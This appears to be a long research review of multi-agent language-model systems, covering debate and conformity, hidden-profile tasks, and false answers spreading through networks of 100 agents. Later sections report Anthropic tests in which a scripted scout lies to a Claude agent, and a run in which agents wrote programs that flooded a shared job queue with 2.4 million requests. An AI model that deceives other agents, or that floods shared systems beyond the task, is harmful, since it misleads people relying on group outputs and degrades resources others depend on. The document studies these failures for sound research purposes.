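Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks, and none consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even when the debate methods used more computation. But the result can depend on how much computation each method gets. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites equal-budget comparisons in which debate did better at some budgets and repeated sampling from one model did better at others.

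### Groups of strong and weak models

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed three models of different ability. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the models alone scored 82.6% (GPT-4o-mini), 55.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 34.0% (Mistral-7B). Groups of three agents debated for two rounds on questions from MMLU, CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table shows the percentage of questions each group answered correctly by vote before and after the debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

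| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
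| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, for seven on MMLU and for four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but some are large. The group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, but scored 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

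The CommonSenseQA result may be partly due to ambiguous questions. One asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent that switches between two such options may lose a mark without reasoning any worse.

More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like conformity, but it can be sensible for an agent to doubt an answer that no other agent shares if the others are usually right. Deferring to the others does more harm when most of the agents in the group are weak.

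Wynn and colleagues also told the agents to maximise their total payoff, which was 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. This did not significantly reduce harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them. The instruction gave the agents no new way to tell which answer was right.

### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of having a second try. They ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds. The agents answered alone in round one, and in rounds two and three each agent revised its answer after reading the other nine agents' answers.

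The researchers added two controls. In self-correction, each agent revised its answer after seeing only its own previous one. In the unrelated-text control, agents read reasoning about different problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects such as college physics. The last two columns give the average number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that each group used per problem.

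| Test | Model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Debate tokens | Self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
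| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every agent read nine other answers in each revision. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, reading accounted for 15,812 of the 18,240 tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna used three measures to study how debates fail:

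- Majority adoption is the share of agents that give the most common answer from the previous round, whether or not it is right.
- Loss is the share of agents with a correct answer that change to a wrong one.
- The outvoted share is the percentage of problems on which at least one agent has the correct answer but the group's answer is wrong.

The next table gives these measures for the last round, along with the share of wrong answers that agents corrected.

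| Test | Model | Majority adoption | Loss | Correction | Outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| | Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% |
| | Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| | Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| | Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% |

The effect of these rates on a group follows from simple arithmetic. If a share c of the agents is right, v is the loss rate and r is the correction rate, the share that is right after the next revision is

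c′ = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)r.

Suppose five of ten Ministral agents solve a maths problem in round one and the other five give five different wrong answers. The correct answer would win an immediate vote. In round two Ministral's loss rate was 55.5%, so on average 2.2 of the five keep the right answer. If the correction rate was already 10.7%, about 0.5 of the others find it, which makes 2.8 correct agents. In round three the loss rate rises to 70.0%, and only about 1.6 agents are right. Any wrong answer that three agents share would now win. With Qwen's last-round rates, the number of correct agents would instead rise from five to 5.6 and then 6.0.

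Accuracy in the real Ministral groups changed in a similar way on GSM-Hard, falling from 27.7% in round one to 18.3% in round two, then rising to 20.7% in round three. Self-correction reached the right answer in 100 cases where debate did not. In 96 of those cases, at least one agent had started with the right answer, and on average 4.8 agents had.

The 70.0% loss and the 32.3% outvoted share both come from Ministral's results on GSM-Hard, the maths test, and these results need caution. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Ministral often reached the limit of 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard before giving a readable answer, and they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for that test. They kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard, so some of the lost answers there may be unfinished ones. The highest loss rate elsewhere was 21.4%.

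They also call majority adoption the strongest predictor of outvoted answers, but their figures don't support this. Across the six combinations the correlation is about −0.6, and without Ministral's maths result it is only about 0.2. The outvoted share also doesn't isolate harm from debate. On GSM-Hard it was higher after self-correction than after debate for both Qwen (9.3%) and Llama (13.7%). The comparison of final accuracy is much better evidence against these debates than the outvoted share.

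### Why a repeated answer can take over

Estornell and Liu offer a mathematical account of how a majority can pull the other agents along. In their model, an agent first infers a concept θ, meaning its understanding of what the question is about, and then writes a response z that expresses it. When an agent reads question x and responses z₁ to zₙ, the probability of its next response is proportional to

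Σ_θ P(z | θ) P(x | θ) P(θ) ∏ⱼ P(zⱼ | θ).

The product at the end represents the influence of the other agents. Each response that fits a concept multiplies that concept's weight, so the effect of repetition grows exponentially. Suppose an agent given only the question assigns the right concept four times the probability of a wrong one, and each response from the majority fits the wrong concept twice as well as the right one. The two concepts become equally likely after two such responses, and the wrong one is eight times as likely after five.

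Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, the concept they share alone determines the next response. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The proofs assume that the question and the earlier responses affect an agent only through the concept it infers. The formula also treats each response as independent evidence, although ten copies of a model may make the same mistake for the same reason. Results for an unlimited number of responses don't show how strong the effect is among five agents.

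They therefore tested the effect directly by picking an answer at random, arranging for some of 11 responses to give it, and measuring how often a model repeated it in the next round. Models repeated the answer more often when more of the responses gave it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at ICML 2026, predicts a related effect, in which groups adopt a collective bias once conformity exceeds a sharp threshold that depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

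### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues use a different model to argue that debate alone does not raise expected correctness. Each agent has a count for each possible answer, which represents its belief in that answer, and it gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

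Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five first answers will be right. An agent that sees three right and two wrong answers adds them to its counts, which become 6 and 4, so its probability of being right stays at 0.6. If all five answers are right, that probability rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, weighted by how likely each is, the change is zero. The probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

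The group's vote can still become less accurate. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The agents' second answers all depend on the same five first answers, so their errors are no longer independent. This may help explain how debate could make Qwen's arithmetic votes less accurate while the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat.

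The theorem assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds when identical agents all read one another. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. Under this assumption, a correct proof has no more influence than a confident mistake, though supporters of debate hope it has more.

Another theorem, by Hu and colleagues, gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. In their model, a response that strongly fits the true concept raises expected correctness in the next round. This theorem is compatible with the earlier one because the two make different assumptions about whether good answers have more influence than bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two theorems.

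Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers during debate. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried using the majority's answer as a guide. This raised Qwen's average to between 74% and 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the plain vote.

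Debates could also give more influence to confident agents. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this makes accuracy trend upward if confidence goes with correctness. That relationship was weak in Bertalanič and Fortuna's maths debates. Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98%, but only 14% of them were right, and the correct agents were 1.9 points more confident than the others. The gap was larger for Llama agents, at 7.4 points.

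Training can also make debate more accurate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to Choi and colleagues' model, so that each agent judges the debate as well as counting answers. Expected accuracy rises if training makes this critique favour the truth by at least some fixed amount in the early rounds. This result assumes that training succeeds and that the critique remains reliable on new questions.

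### Shared errors and stronger models

Debate is least useful when the agents start with the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, both among the 71 models discussed earlier and in a larger collection of 349. When two of the 349 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often.

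Adding more models helps less and less. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, five judges are equivalent to almost two independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

Most of the debate experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of El and Zou's. Larger models do not clearly avoid the problem. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a plain vote and at most 94.0% with debate. In a preliminary test of a model the same size, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured their highest rate of majority adoption, 95.4%.

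Chen provides evidence about combining the strongest models' answers, but not about debate rounds. On a mix of standard tests, Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 92.3%, while at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7% of questions. Four programs that tried to predict which model to trust captured at most 9% of this 4.4-point difference, so the question gave little indication of which model had the right answer.

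In a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths questions. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. This suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often a whole group fails together, although the 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

In principle, a debate can do better than choosing among the agents' first answers, because an agent may find a solution that none of them had at the start. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, the share of problems that at least one of the ten agents got right rose from 39.7% in round one to 66.3% after one round of debate. But self-correction raised it to 70.0%, so the agents did not need one another's answers to find new solutions.

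### Where debate helps

The best recent evidence for debate comes from groups of different models. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. Debate followed by a majority vote scored between 66.7% and 94.2% across eight subjects and was more accurate than a single answer, self-reflection or a vote without debate.

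This result conflicts with those from small identical agents. Wang and colleagues used stronger models from three companies, so each may add more information that the others lack and be better at evaluating their responses. The difference in tasks may matter too, since Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents also did slightly better with debate on tasks other than maths.

Giving copies of one model different roles is a less reliable way to create variety. On medical questions in Choi and colleagues' study, a group with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a plain vote. But in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ministral-3-8B scored 98% alone on a maths test, 96% after an ordinary debate and 54% when the debaters had highly varied personas. Many of the other models in that study scored 100% alone, so debate could not improve their scores.

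Editing the responses that agents read can also help. Estornell and Liu kept a varied subset of the responses, removed those least relevant to the question, and had a model correct misconceptions in the rest. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 74% to 79% and Llama-3's accuracy on arithmetic from 33% to 48%. The gains were largest when the agents' first responses were similar. Some of the edits made results worse when used alone.

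Preserving disagreement may be useful even when no option is simply right or wrong. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents debated how to invest in past stock markets and tended to converge on similar portfolios. A change designed to keep their views different raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. Over 210 runs, the quality of the agents' reasoning, as scored by another model, had almost no correlation with this ratio (0.07). However, the debating groups beat a portfolio split equally among the available stocks only 33% of the time.

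All these agents could see the same question and background material, unlike groups whose members hold different facts.

### Using disagreement before it disappears

A debate can do harm without changing accuracy if it removes disagreement that would have warned someone of an error. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. Most of the models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, were newer than those in the earlier studies, though many were their makers' cheaper versions. In the first vote, the majority was right on 65.3% of the items that split the judges four to three and on 85.5% of the rest, so a close vote was a useful warning.

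After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. These figures cover only the 291 items on which all seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round. The excluded items were more contested, so the results reflect the easier half of the test.

Conformity seems to explain only part of the rise in unanimity. Although 96.3% of the judges' changes followed the majority they saw, 79.6% of the rise also occurred when Shu asked them to reconsider without showing them anyone else's verdict. Showing them the other judges' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5% of the rise. The judges may share a default opinion that they settle on when they look again. Conformity still had some effect, because when Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of their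 changes followed the random majority.

Debate also made an outside check less useful. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the software tests. Before the debate, this corrected the majority in eight of 2,037 substitutions and never made it worse. After the debate, it changed nothing because a single vote cannot overturn a near-unanimous majority. The benefit before the debate was small, but the result supports checking answers before agents see one another's opinions.

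Another approach is to overrule the majority when a minority seems more reliable (*Minority Sentinel*, Shu, 2026). Shu reports that a trained classifier was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned a majority. A language model given the whole debate was right in only 42.7% of its interventions, so they did more harm than good.

Wang and colleagues' system can instead abstain and pass the question to a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. It uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off that the right answer's average probability meets at least 95% of the time. On a new question, the system keeps every option that meets the cut-off and acts only if exactly one remains. With a cut-off of 0.15, it would act if the top two options averaged 0.80 and 0.12, but would send both to a person if they averaged 0.60 and 0.25.

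A rule based on the probabilities agents assign to each option can catch errors even when all the agents choose the same answer, because they may still give another option a substantial probability. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agents ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions that initially divided them. The rule flagged 81.9% of all 586 cases of wrong agreement in the last round. When it selected a single option before the last round, that option was right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject.

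The rule raises accuracy by leaving harder questions to people, not by making the debate itself more accurate, and people then also have to check some answers that were right. If new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off, the rule guarantees that the options it keeps will include the right answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains. Simpler rules, such as acting only when the top average probability is high enough, caught about as many errors but don't provide the guarantee or a shortlist of options.

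## Groups of Claude agents that each hold part of the evidence

In many teams, unlike the debating groups, each member knows something the others don't, and the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. In August 2026, Anthropic tested groups of its Claude models on this problem, and all but one of the models usually failed to choose the better option.

### The hidden-profile task

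Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced. Everyone in the group receives shared facts, which favour the wrong option. Each member also receives private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the group combines them.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a hiring panel of five agents. Each fact is a positive finding about one of two candidates, and all facts count equally. In the hardest version, the panel has the following facts.

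| | Findings for A | Findings for B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 3 | 1 |
| Each member's private notes | 1 | 2 |
| What each member sees at the start | 4 | 3 |
| All the facts together | 8 | 11 |

B is the stronger candidate, but all five members would vote for A. More members with similar notes would not help, because they would vote for A too.

Discussion can correct this mistake or make it worse. Suppose each member reveals one private finding. If they all reveal one for B, each member now sees four findings for A and seven for B. If they all reveal the one for A, their current choice, each member sees eight for A and three for B. The wrong candidate then looks much stronger, even though everything the members said is true.

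Human groups also struggle with these tasks. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when some facts were private than when everyone had all of them.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The scenarios included hiring, investment and buying property. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

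Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while the other models succeeded between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100%, so the difficulty was combining the facts. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of episodes. The weakest groups did worse than that, probably because the shared facts favored the worse option.

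A group can fail because an agent never shares its private fact, perhaps without realising that the others lack it. It can also fail because an agent mentions the fact but does not press it once the others seem to agree with each other. Both failures are familiar from research on people. Anthropic describes them but does not report how often each occurred.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high score for its newest models, so the 85% figure needs independent confirmation more than the low scores do. The comparison between generations of Claude is useful because the company could test them under the same conditions. But the article does not give the number of facts each agent held or the length of the discussions, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the test. They also cannot tell whether Mythos 5 was trained on similar tasks. Tests of Claude alone also cannot show whether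 other companies' models fail in the same way.

### Other companies' models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on it. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. Anthropic found that more capable Claude models did better in groups, but on HiddenBench the GPT-5 models did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

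In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency, and one option is a city across a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The danger is clear only when the group has both facts, so each agent has to share its fact before it can see why that fact matters.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. Discussion raised the people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 0.8% to 23.3%. With all the facts from the start, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and about 31% for GPT-4.1.

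Agents on HiddenBench failed mainly because they did not share their facts. They could use each other's facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a newer model. In ordinary discussions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, though this count relied on matching text and probably missed paraphrases. But a copy of the model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a copy that read no discussion.

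Mansuri and colleagues studied what happens when agents disagree with the majority. They gave nine models the hiring task for three rounds. In each round, every agent made a public recommendation, could reveal one private note, and gave a separate private answer. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often than the others, but their private answers often moved to the majority's choice. These models also tended to reveal facts that supported their own choice, as in the example where A ends up eight to three ahead. Agents using GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion.

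The researchers use a simple formula to predict whether a small correct minority will grow:

c* = γ / (γ + a).

An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement by stating the majority's answer with probability c. When it does, it also privately adopts that answer with probability a. Agents who see disagreement move to the right answer at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows if c is below a threshold, c*. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so a group whose agents hide half their disagreements can still recover. If a rises to 0.9, c* falls to 0.40 and the same group stays wrong.

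The formula correctly predicted which settings would gain more from discussion, but it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. It tracks the agents' opinions but not the facts they hold, and groups often recovered when an agent revealed a decisive note.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic also tested the opposite risk, that an agent believes a source it should doubt. A Claude agent, the listener, made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. It could not observe the world directly and relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

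Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, and "learn who lies" ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on a road moves at 60 km/h, and the liar reports 15. The average is 45, so a listener following "trust everyone" would choose another road where traffic moves at 50. A listener following "learn who lies" would choose the 60 km/h road once it had identified the liar.

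Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models came closer to detecting the liar perfectly, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

Making agents generally more sceptical might help them resist the liar, but it would make the hidden-profile problem worse. A decisive private fact and a lie both come from one agent and go against what the others seem to believe, so an agent that discounts anything only one source reports would reject both. Anthropic argues that trust should depend on the situation, just as courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness.

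An agent could tell the lie from the private fact in these tests by checking for contradictions. The lie conflicts with other reports about the same thing, while the private fact adds something nobody else has reported. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so its hidden-profile score probably does not come from simply trusting everyone.

Imel and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in other models. They wrote 60 decision problems and varied whether the helpful and misleading facts were shared or private. A model then made each decision from a shortened record of the discussion. When the record favoured facts that few agents had stated, accuracy was 90 to 97% if the private facts were helpful and the shared facts were misleading, but only 18 to 40% if this was reversed. Averaged over all arrangements, favouring rare facts was no better than keeping facts at random.

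The models also gave extra weight to facts labeled as stated by several agents. Removing these labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points in the usual hidden-profile arrangement. But when the shared facts were the helpful ones, removing the labels lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 11 points.

A group can also answer correctly without noticing that a source is unreliable. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which one agent had misleading information about a patient or a disaster. GPT, Gemini and Qwen groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Many questions did not depend on the false information, which then stayed in the group's shared notes. When models wrote broader care plans from notes that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based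 on accurate notes.

Wan and colleagues also tested a procedure that compares the agents' claims and resolves conflicts before any agent answers. On average, it more than quadrupled the rate at which groups identified the misleading agent. In the main tests, though, the system was looking for exactly one unreliable source, and Anthropic's listener did not have that information.

### Copies of a model that make the same choice

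Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and also the same choices when no option is right or wrong. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

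In a hidden-profile task, copies of Claude that read the shared facts will probably start with the same wrong choice, so their early agreement is little evidence that the choice is right.

Similar behaviour can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that each sent 30 requests a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

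The queue is weaker evidence of similarity than the branch names, because people competing for limited slots might also send as many requests as they could. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

### Getting agents to share what they know

Asking agents to share their information helps only partly. On three HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7% when told that agents might hold different facts, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Single agents given all the facts scored 73.3%.

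A more structured discussion worked better. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The gain on a typical task may be smaller for Gemini-2.5-Flash, because its groups already scored 55.0% in ordinary discussions across all 65 tasks.

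Adding an agent whose job is to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Mansuri and colleagues had more consistent results when they told agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed. Agents then hid their disagreement less often, and groups gained more from discussion.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a controller to manage the discussion. It can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a new fact, or prompt the agent that disagrees most to explain why. The best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when the agents took turns. The controller needs extra computation because it tries out several messages before choosing one. The comparison may also be uneven. The scores with the controller are multiples of 1/45 and those without it are multiples of 1/195,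 which suggests that the two conditions used different numbers of tasks or repeats.

A language model can also help people share information. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and suggested alternatives when people seemed to agree too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without help. Because success required unanimity and the groups with help were more often unanimous, some of the improvement may come from greater agreement instead of better use of the facts.

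HiddenBench may make remedies that draw out private facts look more useful than they would be in practice, because its private facts always support the right answer. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.3% when it saw only the private facts, about 21 points higher than when it saw all the facts. In a real team, a fact that only one member knows may be misleading.

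## Question-answering networks in which false answers spread

The hidden-profile groups were small, and each agent could read every other agent's messages. In a larger network, an agent hears from only some of the others, so a false answer can reach it through several agents that never saw any evidence. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) studied this problem in networks of 100 agents with different documents.

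### A hundred agents with different documents

The agents were copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Connections ran one way, from an agent that gave an answer to one that read it, and a few agents had far more readers than the rest. At least 35% of the agents received a document containing the answer. The others received random documents that could be wrong, incomplete or empty. In each of ten rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest answers and chose between the correct answer, a false one and "don't know".

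Jain and colleagues count any wrong answer in these experiments as a hallucination. An agent that accurately repeats a misleading document therefore counts as hallucinating, even though it invented nothing.

The questions came from news articles, old books, and Wikipedia facts that changed after the model's training data ended. The researchers also varied how much an agent could write to its neighbours. The table shows the average share of agents in each state after the last round.

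| Questions | Message | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Answer only | 58.9% | 41.1% | 0% |
| | 50 tokens | 62.3% | 25.1% | 12.7% |
| | 100 tokens | 65.6% | 23.4% | 11.0% |
| Books | Answer only | 53.7% | 46.3% | 0% |
| | 50 tokens | 63.1% | 24.5% | 12.3% |
| | 100 tokens | 69.7% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Changed facts | Answer only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0% |
| | 50 tokens | 51.0% | 32.8% | 16.1% |
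| | 100 tokens | 53.9% | 30.6% | 15.5% |

Wrong answers were less common when messages were longer, but much of the reduction came from agents responding that they didn't know. On the news questions, 50 tokens of explanation lowered the share of wrong answers by 16 percentage points but raised the share of correct ones by about three.

When agents exchanged answers alone, the results had a standard deviation of about 41 points. The maximum possible for a share that averages 59% is 49 points, so many networks probably ended nearly unanimous, some on the right answer and others on the wrong one. When they also exchanged explanations, the standard deviation fell to about four points for news and books. This drop is so large that the paper may have averaged the two conditions differently.

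Questions about facts that had changed were the hardest, probably because every copy of the model had learned the same outdated answer. Larger networks often did better on news and books, but on changed facts they ended with a smaller share of correct agents.

### An equation for the average agent

Tracking every possible combination of answers among 100 agents is impractical. A mean-field model instead follows the average share of agents in each state, which describes the whole population well when it is large. Jain and colleagues used such a model, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) gives a simpler derivation.

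The paper's example is a question about where Alice left her book. One agent has read that she put it in the drawer, and another has read only that she left the room. "In the drawer" is a correct answer (state T), "I don't know" is an uncertain answer (state D), and "on the table" is a hallucination (state H). The shares of agents in these states are ρ_T, ρ_D and ρ_H, which add up to 1.

At each step, one of the N agents, picked at random, reads its neighbours' answers and answers again. Let κ_DH be the probability that an uncertain agent switches to the false answer when it updates, and define κ_TH, κ_HD and κ_HT in the same way. The chance that the chosen agent is uncertain and then switches to the false answer is ρ_D κ_DH. Each switch of this kind raises ρ_H by 1/N. If N updates count as one unit of time, so that each agent updates once on average, the false share changes at the rate

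dρ_H/dt = ρ_D κ_DH + ρ_T κ_TH − ρ_H (κ_HD + κ_HT).

The first two terms give the rate at which agents adopt the false answer, and the last gives the rate at which they drop it. Suppose 30% of agents are wrong, 40% are uncertain and 30% are correct. If κ_DH is 0.2, κ_TH is 0.05, and κ_HD and κ_HT are both 0.1, the net rate is 0.08 + 0.015 − 0.06 = 0.035, so the false share is growing by 3.5 percentage points per unit of time.

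The probabilities themselves change as the neighbours' answers change. Both papers model this by giving each state a score u, which depends on what the agent has read and what it answered before. The agent moves to state b with probability

e^(u_b) / (e^(u_T) + e^(u_D) + e^(u_H)).

If the correct answer scores 1 and the other two states score 0, the agent answers correctly 58% of the time and falsely 21% of the time. If neighbours repeating the false answer raise its score to 1, the correct and false answers each have a probability of 42%.

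Jain and colleagues tested their version of the model on 100 agents running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. One question was who invented printing with movable type. Of the agents, 20% had text supporting the correct answer, Bi Sheng, 30% had text crediting Gutenberg, and 50% had irrelevant text. They fitted the model to the first 150 interactions, then compared its predictions with the actual share of agents that answered correctly. Over ten runs, the average correlation was 0.93 when they estimated the switching probabilities directly and 0.90 when they used the scores.

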